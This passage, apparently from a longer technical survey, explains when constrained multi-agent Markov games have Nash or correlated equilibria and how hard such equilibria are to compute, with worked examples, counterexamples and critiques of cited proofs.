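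An equilibrium is a profile in which each agent's policy solves that agent's program, so proving that one exists means showing that some profile is a fixed point, or a best response to itself. For games without constraints, the classical proofs apply a fixed-point argument to the policies themselves. This works because an agent's optimal stationary policies can mix the optimal actions in each state in any proportions, so they form a convex set.

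With a budget, that convexity can disappear. Suppose a single agent moves from one state to a second with probability u, where it takes a costly action with probability v. The costly action earns 1 and costs 1, and the budget is 1/2. Ignoring discounting, the reward and cost are both uv, so the policies (u, v) = (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) are both optimal. Their midpoint has cost 9/16, which breaks the budget, as in the two-agent game. Averaging the two occupancy measures instead keeps the reward and cost at 1/2, so the resulting policy is also optimal.

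The proof therefore uses lists of occupancy measures (d₁, …, dₘ), one for each agent. Dividing dᵢ(s, aᵢ) by the total for state s gives agent i's policy. The proof then maps each list to the set of all lists that contain one optimal solution to each of the m linear programs for these policies.

In a state that an agent never visits, the division is impossible and the policy is undetermined. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak therefore first assume that the game starts in every state with positive probability, so that every state is visited. For any other starting distribution, they add a 1/k chance of starting in one of the missing states, loosen the budgets slightly and let k grow. The equilibria of these modified games have a limit point, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

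The hardest step is to show that an agent's feasible set varies continuously with the other agents' policies. Because costs vary continuously, it is easy to show that if feasible responses and the other agents' policies both converge, the limiting response is feasible against the limiting policies. It is harder to show that if a response is feasible now, a nearby one remains feasible after the other agents change their policies slightly.

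Slater's condition supplies the nearby response. Suppose agent i uses its whole budget, and a small change by the others pushes its cost up to bᵢ + τ. The agent also has a slack policy, whose cost after the change is still bᵢ − σ for some σ > 0. Mixing the two occupancy measures with weights 1 − λ and λ gives a cost of

(1 − λ)(bᵢ + τ) + λ(bᵢ − σ),

which equals bᵢ when λ = τ/(τ + σ). As τ shrinks, so does λ, and the repaired response approaches the original one.

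In the two-agent game, let y = 0.8 and x = 0.625, so that the cost is exactly 1/2. If agent 2 moves to y = 0.85, the cost rises to 0.531. Agent 1's slack policy x = 0 has σ = 1/2, so giving it a weight of λ = 0.059 brings the cost back to 1/2, and x falls only to 0.588.

When the feasible set varies continuously, so does the best achievable reward, by Berge's maximum theorem (a standard result on optimization under changing constraints). A limit of best responses is therefore a best response to the limiting policies. Kakutani's fixed point theorem then applies. By this theorem, if a map sends each point of a compact convex set to a nonempty convex subset of that set and has this limit property, then some point belongs to its own image.

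The fixed point is a list of occupancy measures (d₁*, …, dₘ*) in which each dᵢ* solves agent i's program, given the policies derived from the other agents' measures. The corresponding policies form an equilibrium. Since each agent faces a CMDP, none of them can gain by using memory. Altman and Shwartz also proved the converse, that every stationary equilibrium arises in this way, so the stationary equilibria correspond exactly to the fixed points of m coupled linear programs. Kakutani's theorem gives no procedure for finding a fixed point.

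### What happens without slack

A small invented game with one state shows why the proof needs slack. Agent 1 chooses action A with probability p, and agent 2 chooses A with probability q. Agent 1 receives a reward of 1 whenever it chooses A, so its expected reward is p. It also incurs a cost of 1 when both choose A, so its expected cost is pq, which must not exceed its budget d. Agent 2 has no cost constraint. It gains 1/2 if both choose A, loses 1/2 if it alone chooses A, and gets nothing from B, so its expected reward is q(p − 1/2).

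Agent 1 wants p as large as its budget allows. Agent 2 wants q = 1 if p is above 1/2 and q = 0 if p is below 1/2, and it is indifferent at p = 1/2.

Let d = 0.1. If p were above 1/2, agent 2 would choose q = 1, and the budget would limit agent 1 to p = 0.1. If p were below 1/2, agent 2 would choose q = 0, the cost would be 0, and agent 1 would choose p = 1. This leaves p = 1/2, which is agent 1's best response only if 0.1/q = 1/2. The unique equilibrium is therefore p = 1/2 and q = 0.2. For any budget d between 0 and 1/2, the same reasoning gives p = 1/2 and q = 2d.

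Now let d = 0. The feasible profiles are those with p = 0 or q = 0, and agent 1 always has a feasible response because p = 0 has cost 0. But the strong Slater condition fails because no policy has cost below 0, and the game has no equilibrium. If q = 0, agent 1 chooses p = 1, and agent 2's best response is then q = 1. For any q > 0, agent 1 must choose p = 0, and agent 2's best response is then q = 0.

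As d shrinks, the equilibria (0.5, 2d) converge to (0.5, 0), which is feasible when d = 0 but isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1's feasible set jumps at that point. The set contains only p = 0 for every positive q, but everything up to p = 1 at q = 0. Slater's condition would guarantee a nearby feasible response, but none exists here.

The game has no exact equilibrium, but it does have approximate ones. At p = 0 and q = 2ε, agent 1 has no other feasible choice, and agent 2 loses only ε compared with choosing q = 0, so this is an ε-equilibrium for every small positive ε. A game without slack can also have an exact equilibrium. If agent 2 earned 1 for B and nothing for A, it would always choose B, and p = 1, q = 0 would be an equilibrium with d = 0. The strong Slater condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a game that fails it needs a separate argument to establish whether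 an equilibrium exists.

### Infinitely many states

Queue lengths and stock levels have no natural upper limit, so models of them often have countably infinite state spaces. The existence proof for finite games then fails because it needs a compact set. A sequence of occupancy measures can put its weight on longer and longer queues without converging to any occupancy measure, so Kakutani's theorem (or its infinite-dimensional version) no longer applies to the set of all probability measures on state-action pairs.

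In 2006, Jorge Alvarez-Mena and Onésimo Hernández-Lerma gave conditions under which the infinite game has a stationary constrained Nash equilibrium, by approximating it with finite games. As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak describe the result, it allows compact sets of actions but assumes discounted, bounded costs and the Slater condition. It also requires a growing sequence of finite sets of states that together cover the state space, and the chance of jumping in one step from a set to outside the next one must tend to zero along the sequence.

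Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove existence without the finite approximation. They first treat all the agents as one controller that coordinates their actions, and consider the joint occupancy measures this controller can produce from the given starting distribution. These measures form a compact convex set even when the state space is infinite. Dropping the other agents' actions from each measure gives a smaller set for agent i, which is also compact and convex. They then apply a fixed point argument to the product of these sets over all agents. The agents coordinate only within the proof, and their policies in the resulting equilibrium are independent.

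Their theorem also allows unbounded costs. It assumes that action sets are compact, that transition probabilities and costs vary continuously with the actions, that the strong Slater condition holds, and that a function w(s) ≥ 1 bounds the size of every reward and cost in state s. The discounted total of w beyond step k must tend to zero as k grows, at a rate that holds for all policies. Very large values of w must likewise contribute little to its expectation at each step.

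A queue with at most one arrival per step satisfies these conditions if the cost at each step equals the queue length and the initial length has a finite mean. We can take the bounding function w to be one plus the length. The queue grows by at most t in t steps, and discounting outweighs this linear growth for every γ < 1. An earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues imposed its conditions on w², which would exclude this queue if its initial length had infinite variance.

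### Continuous states

Continuous states, such as positions or temperatures, create a further difficulty, even in games without constraints. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the interval is divided into n equal stripes, and two agents both play action 1 on odd stripes and action 2 on even ones, so their actions always match. As n grows, each agent's policy, averaged over any fixed region, approaches a fair coin toss. But two agents who toss separate coins match only half the time. The reward under the limiting policies therefore differs from the limit of the rewards, and the fixed point argument fails.

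One remedy is to consider only games in which matching doesn't matter. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* assumes additive rewards and additive transitions (ARAT). With two agents, each reward and cost is the sum of a term that depends on the state and agent 1's action and a term that depends on the state and agent 2's action. The transition probabilities split in the same way, as if a random draw in each state picked the agent whose action determines the next state. A stationary constrained Nash equilibrium exists if the transitions also have a density with respect to a fixed probability measure, payoffs and densities are continuous in the actions, and the Slater condition holds. It remains an equilibrium even when agents can deviate to strategies that use memory.

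Additivity excludes most games in which agents must coordinate or avoid collisions. The two-agent game isn't additive, because its reward contains the term 3xy and its cost is xy.

François Dufour and Tomás Prieto-Rumeau, who proved the additive result, later replaced additivity with other conditions. Their 2023 paper, *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, studies undiscounted totals over unlimited time. The games are uniformly absorbing, which means that whatever the agents do, the process reaches a set of states without further rewards within a bounded expected time, and the probability that this takes more than t steps tends to zero uniformly over the agents' policies as t grows. A discounted game has this form if we treat discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the game ends at each step. They prove that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists if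 payoffs are bounded, the transition densities satisfy suitable continuity conditions and the Slater condition holds.

The continuity conditions matter because stationary equilibria can fail to exist even in quite regular games. Levy and McLennan constructed a discounted game without constraints that has no stationary equilibrium. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, adapt this example to games with constraints. The adapted example satisfies their assumptions, which include bounded costs that are continuous in the actions and transition densities that vary continuously with the actions in the average sense. For this class of games, they prove two weaker results.

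The first concerns approximate equilibria. For every ε > 0, the agents have stationary policies that exceed no budget by more than ε and from which no agent can gain more than ε by a feasible deviation. The proof groups the states into countably many cells on which costs and transitions are almost constant, loosens the budgets by ε/2 and applies the theorem for countable state spaces. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak leave open whether an ε-equilibrium exists in the stricter sense, which allows no overspending.

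Loosening the budgets creates slack, so this result doesn't need the strict inequality in Slater's condition. In the invented game with d = 0, a budget of ε/2 gives the equilibrium p = 0.5 and q = ε, where agent 1 earns 1/2 and exceeds its original budget by ε/2. In the stricter ε-equilibrium at p = 0 and q = 2ε, agent 1 earns 0. An arbitrarily small tolerance in the budget can therefore greatly change what an agent earns.

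The second result uses a different kind of equilibrium, the weak correlated equilibrium of Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial. A common lottery picks the joint action in each state, and each agent decides in advance whether to accept it. An agent that declines plays a policy of its own choice, while the others still draw their joint action from the lottery. The lottery is an equilibrium if it meets all the constraints and no agent can do better with a feasible policy of its own. Agents that accept the lottery can't change their action after the draw, so the requirement is weaker than for an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

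Jaśkiewicz and Nowak obtain a weak correlated equilibrium as a limit of approximate equilibria. The limit can be correlated even when the agents' policies are independent, as with the stripes, where joint behaviour converges to a lottery that puts half its weight on "both play 1" and half on "both play 2". Independent policies can't reproduce this lottery. The theorem needs a uniform Slater condition, under which each agent can meet its constraints with at least some fixed amount of slack, whatever stationary policies the others use. The strong Slater condition implies this in a finite discounted game, but with infinitely many states the slack could get arbitrarily close to zero as the others' policies vary. In additive games the correlation doesn't affect payoffs, so the agents can play their individual parts of the lottery independently and still be in equilibrium.

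### What changes when all agents share the constraints

If both agents in the invented game with d = 0 must keep pq at 0, then p = 1 and q = 0 is an equilibrium. Agent 2 would gain by raising q, but doing so would now violate its own constraint. When only agent 1 had to respect the budget, such deviations destroyed the equilibrium.

If the agents also have the same reward, every finite discounted game with at least one feasible profile has an equilibrium. A feasible profile with the highest reward is one, because any deviation that the constraint allows leads to another feasible profile, which can't have a higher reward. This argument doesn't require a Slater condition. In the two-agent game, it gives the equilibrium x = y = √½, with a reward of 3.09. The argument extends to Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from a unilateral deviation. It fails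 for playerwise constraints, because an allowed deviation can then leave the feasible region.

For agents with conflicting rewards, the older theorems concern static games, in which each agent chooses one vector of numbers. Jordan and Kamgarpour compare the two classical ones. Debreu's theorem of 1952 covers playerwise constraints. It requires that every agent have a feasible response to whatever the others might choose, and that the best achievable payoff vary continuously. The invented game shows that the first condition is not enough alone. Rosen's theorem of 1965 covers shared constraints. It drops the requirement on responses, but it needs each agent's payoff to be concave in that agent's own choice and the feasible region C to be convex as a whole.

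Rosen's proof considers only feasible profiles. It maps each feasible profile x to the profiles y in C that maximize the sum of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where each agent's payoff is evaluated at its own choice in y and the others' choices in x. Because C is convex, the maximizers form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives a profile x* that is among the maximizers when x = x*. If some agent had a feasible and profitable deviation from x*, that deviation alone would raise the sum, so x* would not be a maximizer.

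Constraints that multiply the agents' choices together usually break Rosen's assumption that the feasible region is convex. The region xy ≤ 1/2 in the two-agent game isn't convex, but Debreu's theorem still covers the game because each agent can always choose 0. Neither theorem applies to Jordan and Kamgarpour's example, where the product (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11, because the feasible region consists of two separate curved pieces and agent 2 has no feasible response to x₁ = 1/2.

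To cover such games, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume shared constraints, written as cⱼ(x) ≥ αⱼ, and require every payoff and every cⱼ to be concave in each agent's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. At every feasible point, each agent must also be able to move its own strategy in a direction that increases every cⱼ that equals αⱼ. This condition excludes, for example, the region (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≥ 0, which consists of two squares that touch at one corner. At that corner, neither agent can change the product by moving alone, and the set of feasible responses changes abruptly. Their theorem states that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists under these assumptions if some profile is feasible.

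The proof replaces convexity with contractibility. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its points without leaving itself. Discs and crescents are contractible, but rings are not. If a compact contractible set is regular enough, every continuous map from the set to itself leaves at least one point fixed. This can fail on a ring, because a rotation can move every point.

When two agents each choose one number, the shrinking takes two stages. For each x₁ that occurs in a connected piece of the feasible region, the feasible values of x₂ form an interval because of concavity, and this interval varies continuously with x₁.

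1. Keep x₁ fixed and slide x₂ to the midpoint of its interval. The whole piece collapses onto a curve.
2. Slide x₁ to the midpoint of its own range, and let x₂ follow along the curve. The curve collapses to a point.

The last step is to define a continuous map whose fixed points are equilibria. If both agents responded at once, the new pair of choices might be infeasible, so one agent first moves to its best feasible response and the other then responds to the result. A small penalty on large choices makes each best response unique, and the penalty goes to zero at the end of the proof. A pair that neither move changes is an equilibrium. The proof considers only one connected piece of the feasible region. This is enough because a feasible deviation by one agent follows a straight line inside the region and can't reach another piece.

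Jordan and Kamgarpour state the theorem for strategies of any dimension, but it is false in two dimensions. Let each agent choose an arrow of length at most 1 in the plane, and let the shared constraint require the scalar product x₁ · x₂ to be at least 1/2. The payoffs are u₁ = x₁ · Rx₂ and u₂ = x₂ · Rx₁, where R is an anticlockwise rotation by 30 degrees, so each agent's payoff is highest when its arrow points 30 degrees anticlockwise from the other's. All the assumptions hold, because the payoffs and the constraint are linear in each agent's own arrow, and each agent can increase the scalar product by moving its arrow in the direction of the other's.

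Every best response has length 1, so both arrows would have length 1 at an equilibrium. An angle of 30 degrees between them is then feasible, since its cosine is 0.87. But agent 1 would have to be 30 degrees ahead of agent 2 while agent 2 was 30 degrees ahead of agent 1, which is impossible, so no equilibrium exists. The contraction fails at its second stage because the constraint forces each arrow to have a length of at least 1/2. The range of x₁ is therefore a ring, and sliding x₁ to the centre takes it out of the feasible region. The argument is sound for two agents who each choose one number, which covers the two-agent game and the example with two curved pieces. For other games, a valid theorem would have to assume contractibility or derive it from stronger conditions.

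The theorem also assumes that some profile is feasible. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that finding one is NP-hard even for shared constraints of this kind, so this assumption may be hard to check for large games.

### Why Markov games remain open

Even a corrected theorem of this type wouldn't cover Markov games with several states, because an agent's reward and cost in these games are in general not concave in its own policy, as the example with probabilities u and v in two successive states showed. Jordan and Kamgarpour list these games as future work.

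Occupancy measures restore linearity for one agent at a time, but agent i's occupancy measure has to satisfy conservation equations that contain the other agents' policies, because those policies affect the transitions. Each equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities that both hold with equality, and no direction of movement increases the slack in both. The condition that Jordan and Kamgarpour impose on the boundary therefore fails everywhere. Agent 1's occupancy measure also changes when agent 2 changes its policy, even if agent 1's policy stays the same. Treating the conservation equations as shared constraints would therefore forbid deviations that the Markov game allows.

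Ni and colleagues study constrained correlated equilibria, in which a common signal may coordinate the agents and no agent can gain from a feasible unilateral change. The joint occupancy measures of coordinated policies that meet a shared constraint form a convex set. Every constrained Nash equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium, so the strong Slater condition guarantees that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists. The question is whether a weaker condition is enough.

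Ni and colleagues use a one-shot example to show that the strong Slater condition can't simply be dropped for playerwise constraints. Two agents each choose 1 or 2, and both earn 1 if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 2; otherwise both earn 0. Agent 1's constraint requires the outcome (1, 1) to have a probability of at least 1/2, and agent 2's requires (1, 2) to have a probability of at least 1/3. In any feasible joint policy, agent 2 can switch to always choosing 2, which raises its reward by at least 1/2 and still satisfies its own constraint, but violates agent 1's. So no constrained correlated equilibrium exists, even though both agents have the same reward. Ni and colleagues therefore call the condition necessary, but the example shows only that some games without it have no equilibrium.

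For shared constraints in games with a finite horizon, they propose a much weaker condition. At every joint policy where some constraint is tight, each agent must be able to randomize over all its deterministic ways of changing its actions, using each with positive probability, and still satisfy the constraints. For example, a game with four joint actions meets this condition if each joint action must have a probability of at least 1/4. The only feasible policy is the uniform one, so no agent has any slack, but that policy is an equilibrium because no feasible deviation changes the outcome.

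Ni and colleagues state that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists whenever this weaker condition holds, but their proof has a gap. They look for a fixed point of the union of the agents' response sets, and a point in that union has to be a best response for only one of the agents. Kakutani's theorem also requires convex sets, and a union of convex sets need not be convex. For one-shot games with shared constraints, *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* requires only a feasible joint policy for existence, but it tests only deterministic deviations, so its equilibrium condition is easier to satisfy. Ni and colleagues leave open whether a comparable condition guarantees a constrained Nash equilibrium in Markov games with shared constraints and conflicting rewards.

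## Choosing an equilibrium that can be computed

Once we know an equilibrium exists, we still need to know how to find it and how long the search will take. In games without constraints, Nash equilibria are hard to compute. The usual solution is to coordinate the agents with a common signal, because the resulting correlated equilibria are often easy to compute. When an agent's budget depends on what the others do, this works only in special cases.

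### Hard problems that always have a solution

In the best equilibrium of the two-agent game, both agents choose action 2 with probability √½. This number is irrational, so a computer working with fractions can only approximate it. Complexity theorists therefore ask how the time needed to find an ε-equilibrium grows with the size of the game and with 1/ε. They call an algorithm efficient if this time grows no faster than a polynomial in these two quantities.

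The obstacle to computing Nash equilibria is a class of problems called PPAD, which is defined by a search problem that can be pictured as a network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. The network is far too large to draw, but a short program lists the streets at any junction. We know one junction where a route begins and must find another where a route begins or ends. One must exist, because the route from the known junction can never return to a junction it has passed and so must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve this street problem efficiently, and PPAD-complete if the converse holds too.

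Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) note in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that a series of papers up to 2009 proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. A one-shot game is a constrained Markov game with one state and budgets that never bind, so finding a constrained Nash equilibrium is at least as hard.

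Correlated equilibria of one-shot games are much easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and each condition of the form "an agent told to play a doesn't gain by playing a′" is a linear inequality in them, so a linear program finds an equilibrium. In a Markov game with a finite horizon and no budgets, we can work backwards from the last step. We solve such a program in each state of that step, add the resulting values, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, to the rewards of the step before, and repeat until we reach the first step.

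A discounted game has no last step, so a stationary policy has to be an equilibrium given the future values that the policy itself produces. This is again a fixed-point problem. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in 2022 that finding even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. In this weaker kind of equilibrium, an agent must accept or decline the signal before seeing it, as in the weak correlated equilibria of the previous section. In the games they used to prove hardness, only one agent acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate and the problem reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem is still PPAD-complete when both agents affect the rewards, only one controls the transitions, and each has two actions.

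Without budgets, we can avoid this difficulty by letting the policy depend on the step number. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 917 steps add less than 0.01 to the discounted total, so a finite-horizon solution, computed backward from the last step, is accurate enough. This backward method doesn't work with a long-run budget, because how much of the budget an agent may use in one state depends on how much it uses in all the others.

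### What constraints add

With constraints, even finding a feasible profile can be hard. Suppose each of many radio nodes picks one of two frequencies, certain pairs of nodes interfere if they pick the same one, and a shared budget limits the expected number of interfering pairs. The expected number is linear in each node's own probability of picking the first frequency, so each node's feasible response set is an interval. Linearity also lets us move the nodes one at a time to probability 0 or 1 without increasing the expected number. A feasible profile therefore exists only if some fixed assignment of frequencies meets the budget. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions we can check efficiently. The NP-hardness that Jordan and Kamgarpour point out for shared constraints is of this kind,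 and goes back to a 1986 result by Hans Witsenhausen. Coordination doesn't help, because a lottery over assignments can meet the budget only if at least one of the assignments does.

Constraints can also make games harder to solve. Linear programming can solve unconstrained two-player zero-sum games. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that zero-sum problems with coupled constraints are PPAD-hard if the payoffs are not convex-concave (convex for one agent and concave for the other). In 2024, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that if the two agents have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even with convex-concave payoffs.

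Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) sketch a construction that shows how this can happen. Agent 2 earns B(a₁, a₂), where B is any payoff table, and agent 1 earns −B(a₁, a₂). Agent 1's constraint requires it to choose its actions with the same probabilities as agent 2, which has no constraint. Agent 2's strategy therefore determines agent 1's, whatever agent 1's reward. At an equilibrium, both agents use some mixture h, and h is a best response for agent 2 to h. So h is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

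### The definition of a constrained correlated equilibrium

Let π be a joint policy, so that π(a | s) is a lottery over joint actions in state s and need not be a product. A mediator, such as a server, draws a joint action from the lottery and tells each agent only its own part aᵢ. A modification φᵢ is a rule for replacing this recommendation. It gives the probability φᵢ(a′ᵢ | s, aᵢ) that agent i plays a′ᵢ in state s when told to play aᵢ. If agent i uses this rule and the others obey, the agents follow the joint policy

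(φᵢ ∘ π)(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) = Σ_{aᵢ} φᵢ(a′ᵢ | s, aᵢ) π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s).

The policy π is a constrained correlated equilibrium if Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every agent i and

Rᵢ(π) ≥ Rᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) for every agent i and every φᵢ with Cᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) ≤ bᵢ.

If the agents may use only modifications that ignore the recommendation, the same conditions define a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases by letting Φ denote the set of modifications the agents may use. If π is a product policy, the definition reduces to that of a constrained Nash equilibrium.

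A modification has to satisfy only the deviating agent's own budget. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, define it as having to satisfy every agent's budget, but their analysis uses only the deviating agent's. The two requirements are equivalent for a shared constraint. For playerwise constraints, requiring agents to respect each other's budgets can create extra equilibria, as Braouezec and Kiani showed for Nash equilibria.

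The coin-toss lottery from the first section is a constrained correlated equilibrium of the two-agent game. It picks "both choose 1" or "both choose 2" and earns 3.5. The agents have the same reward and share the constraint, and no joint policy within the budget earns more, so no feasible modification is profitable. But the budget limits only the average cost over the lottery, and an agent told to choose action 2 knows that the cost will be 1 this time.

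Constraints can also turn a lottery over joint actions into an equilibrium when it wouldn't otherwise be one. In an example from *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, two drivers each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. They earn 8 each if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. Otherwise, the aggressive driver earns 10 and the peaceful one 3. A lottery picks with equal probability whether only the first driver is aggressive, only the second, or both, so each earns 4.33 on average. A driver told to be aggressive expects 5 from obeying and 5.5 from being peaceful, so the lottery isn't an ordinary correlated equilibrium. It is a constrained correlated equilibrium because the example's constraint forbids the profitable deviations. Both drivers would earn more at the game's ordinary mixed Nash equilibrium, where each expects 6.

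### Which deviations to test

Without constraints, testing deterministic modifications is enough, because randomizing between modifications can't yield a higher reward than the best of them. With a budget, the best deterministic modification may be infeasible while a mixture is both feasible and profitable.

Suppose both agents in the two-agent game independently choose action 2 with probability 0.6. They earn 2.88 at a cost of 0.36. Agent 1 has three deterministic modifications. Always choosing action 2 raises the cost to 0.6, which exceeds the budget. Always choosing action 1 lowers the reward to 2.4, and doing the opposite of every recommendation lowers it to 2.72. The profile therefore passes the deterministic test. But agent 1 can instead choose action 2 with probability 0.83, which uses the whole budget and raises the reward to 3.07. Chen, Ma and Zhou prove with their own example that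 the deterministic test gives a strictly weaker notion of equilibrium.

Ni and colleagues determine how far we can narrow the test in finite-horizon games when π itself depends only on the current state and step. Three classes of modification give the same equilibria:

- randomised modifications that may use the entire history,
- randomised modifications that use only the current state, step and recommendation,
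- a single random draw, made at the start, from the deterministic modifications that use only the current state, step and recommendation.

In the third case, the budget has to hold on average over the draw. Treating the recommendation as part of the state makes the equivalence easier to see. If the other agents obey their recommendations, agent i then faces a CMDP, where memory doesn't help and an optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic policies. We can therefore check a candidate by solving one linear program per agent, as for constrained Nash equilibria.

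We also can't test the recommendations one at a time. In the drivers' example, *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* gives a profile where changing the first driver's response to either signal alone is forbidden or unprofitable, but changing both responses at once is allowed and raises the driver's payoff from 3.67 to 4.33. Many learning algorithms for ordinary correlated equilibria track regret only for changing the response to one recommendation, so they would miss this deviation. Budgets have the same effect, since an agent can use less of its budget under one recommendation and more under another.

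### Two equilibria whose mixture is not one

The ordinary correlated equilibria of a one-shot game form a convex set, because the gain from any fixed modification is linear in π. If a modification yields no gain under two lotteries, it yields none under any mixture of them. With constraints, the set of modifications to test also depends on π, and a mixture of two lotteries may allow a modification that neither lottery allows.

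*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* gives a small example. Two agents each choose A or B. Agent 1 always earns 0. Agent 2 earns 1 at the outcome (A, B), where agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, and 0 otherwise. The agents share a budget of 0, and negative costs count as credits. The outcome (A, B) costs 1, (A, A) costs −1/2, and any outcome in which agent 1 chooses B costs −1.

| Joint policy | Cost | Agent 2's reward | Best feasible reward for agent 2 |
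|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) with probability 2/3, (A, B) with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (B, A) always | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the two | −1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Under the first policy, agent 2 would gain from playing B more often but has no budget left. Under the second, it has plenty of budget but would gain nothing from playing B, because agent 1 never plays A. In the mixture, the unused budget from the second policy offsets the excess cost under the first. Agent 2 can then always play B, with a cost of exactly 0 and a reward of 1/2, so the mixture is far from an equilibrium.

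Multipliers describe the shape of the equilibrium set. Write each cost so that its budget is 0. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* shows that, under a Slater condition, a feasible π is an equilibrium exactly when each agent i has multipliers ηᵢ ≥ 0 for which

Rᵢ(π) ≥ Rᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) − ηᵢ Cᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) for every modification φᵢ, feasible or not.

For fixed multipliers, these inequalities are linear in π and define a convex set. The set of equilibria is a union of such convex sets. Agent 2's multiplier has to be 2/3 at the first equilibrium in the table and 0 at the second, so the two equilibria lie in different convex sets, and the line between them may leave the union.

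In an earlier paper, *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hakami and Dehghan (2014) use multipliers differently. They look for an ordinary correlated equilibrium of the game in which each agent's reward includes the costs weighted by the multipliers. Chen, Ma and Zhou object that such a policy may violate the budgets, as always taking the risk does in the single-agent example from the first section.

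### Finding the best equilibrium, or any equilibrium

In a one-shot game without constraints, a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* proves that, with constraints, even approximating the best equilibrium is NP-hard. For any constant α > 0, it is NP-hard to find a constrained ε-equilibrium whose value is at least α times the best value at an exact equilibrium, where ε = (α/s)² and s is the number of actions per agent. The value can be any given linear function of the joint policy. In the proof, two agents have the same cost functions, so the result covers shared constraints. The games in the proof also satisfy the Slater condition.

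The multipliers lead to an algorithm for small cases. If every agent can always reach a slack of at least ρ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm only needs to consider multipliers that sum to at most 1/ρ. It places a grid over these multipliers, solves a convex problem for each combination, and keeps the best result. With two agents, one constraint each, ρ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the grid has 201 points per agent and about 40,000 combinations. With ten constraints, each agent's grid has more than 10²⁶ points.

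If the numbers of agents and constraints are fixed, this method finds an ε-equilibrium at least as good as the best exact one in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. If ε is fixed instead of the number of constraints, a coarser grid is enough. The running time is then polynomial for a fixed number of actions. In general, it grows roughly like n^(log s) for a game of size n, faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

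*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* left open whether an efficient algorithm could find one constrained equilibrium, regardless of its quality. Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem is PPAD-complete, so coordination doesn't make constrained equilibria easier to find in the worst case.

Their proof extends the game in which agent 1 has to copy agent 2's probabilities. Suppose a mediator now correlates the two agents. Both still choose their actions with overall probabilities h, but their choices may depend on each other. Let v be agent 2's expected reward, so that agent 1 earns −v. Agent 1 may ignore its recommendation and play h independently, since this satisfies its constraint. For this not to be profitable, v can be at most B(h, h), agent 2's reward when both agents draw independently from h. Agent 2 may ignore its recommendation and play any mixture y, so v must be at least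 B(h, y). Together these give

B(h, h) ≥ B(h, y) for every mixture y,

so h is again a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The argument tests only modifications that ignore the recommendation, so it applies to constrained coarse correlated equilibria, and hence also to the stricter constrained correlated equilibria.

The formal version lets agent 1's probabilities differ from agent 2's by a small tolerance. Exact copying then satisfies the constraints with some slack, so the problem remains hard even when a Slater condition holds. The tolerance and the accuracy ε shrink as the game grows. For a fixed accuracy, the n^(log s) algorithm is essentially the best possible if the street problem takes exponential time.

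If each agent's costs depend only on its own action, and every modification ignores the recommendation, the set of feasible modifications is the same for every π. The equilibria then form a convex set again. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* shows that we can find the best one exactly in polynomial time, and that agents who each minimise their own regret reach an ε-equilibrium on average, with ε shrinking like 1/√T after T rounds. A transmitter's power limit is a constraint of this kind. An advertiser's budget in an auction usually isn't, because what the advertiser pays depends on whether it wins. The restriction to coarse equilibria also matters, because if an agent can respond to its recommendation, the cost of a modification depends on how often the mediator sends each recommendation, and so on π.

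### A conflicting claim of polynomial time

Chen, Ma and Zhou state that constrained correlated equilibria of finite-horizon Markov games can be computed in polynomial time. Their primal-dual method produces a sequence of joint policies and returns one of them at random. According to their theorem, the expected gain from a feasible modification and the expected overspending both shrink like 1/√T after T iterations, up to the error allowed in each iteration. With S states, at most A actions per agent and horizon H, the method needs roughly H⁹SA²/ε⁴ samples.

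One-shot games are Markov games with H = 1, so the theorem conflicts with the PPAD-hardness result. If both bounds held, most draws would be approximate equilibria, and we could solve a PPAD-hard problem efficiently by testing draws with linear programs until one passed. No difference in definitions or assumptions resolves the conflict. Both results allow randomised modifications, tolerate small errors, assume some slack and measure an agent's gains against its own constraints.

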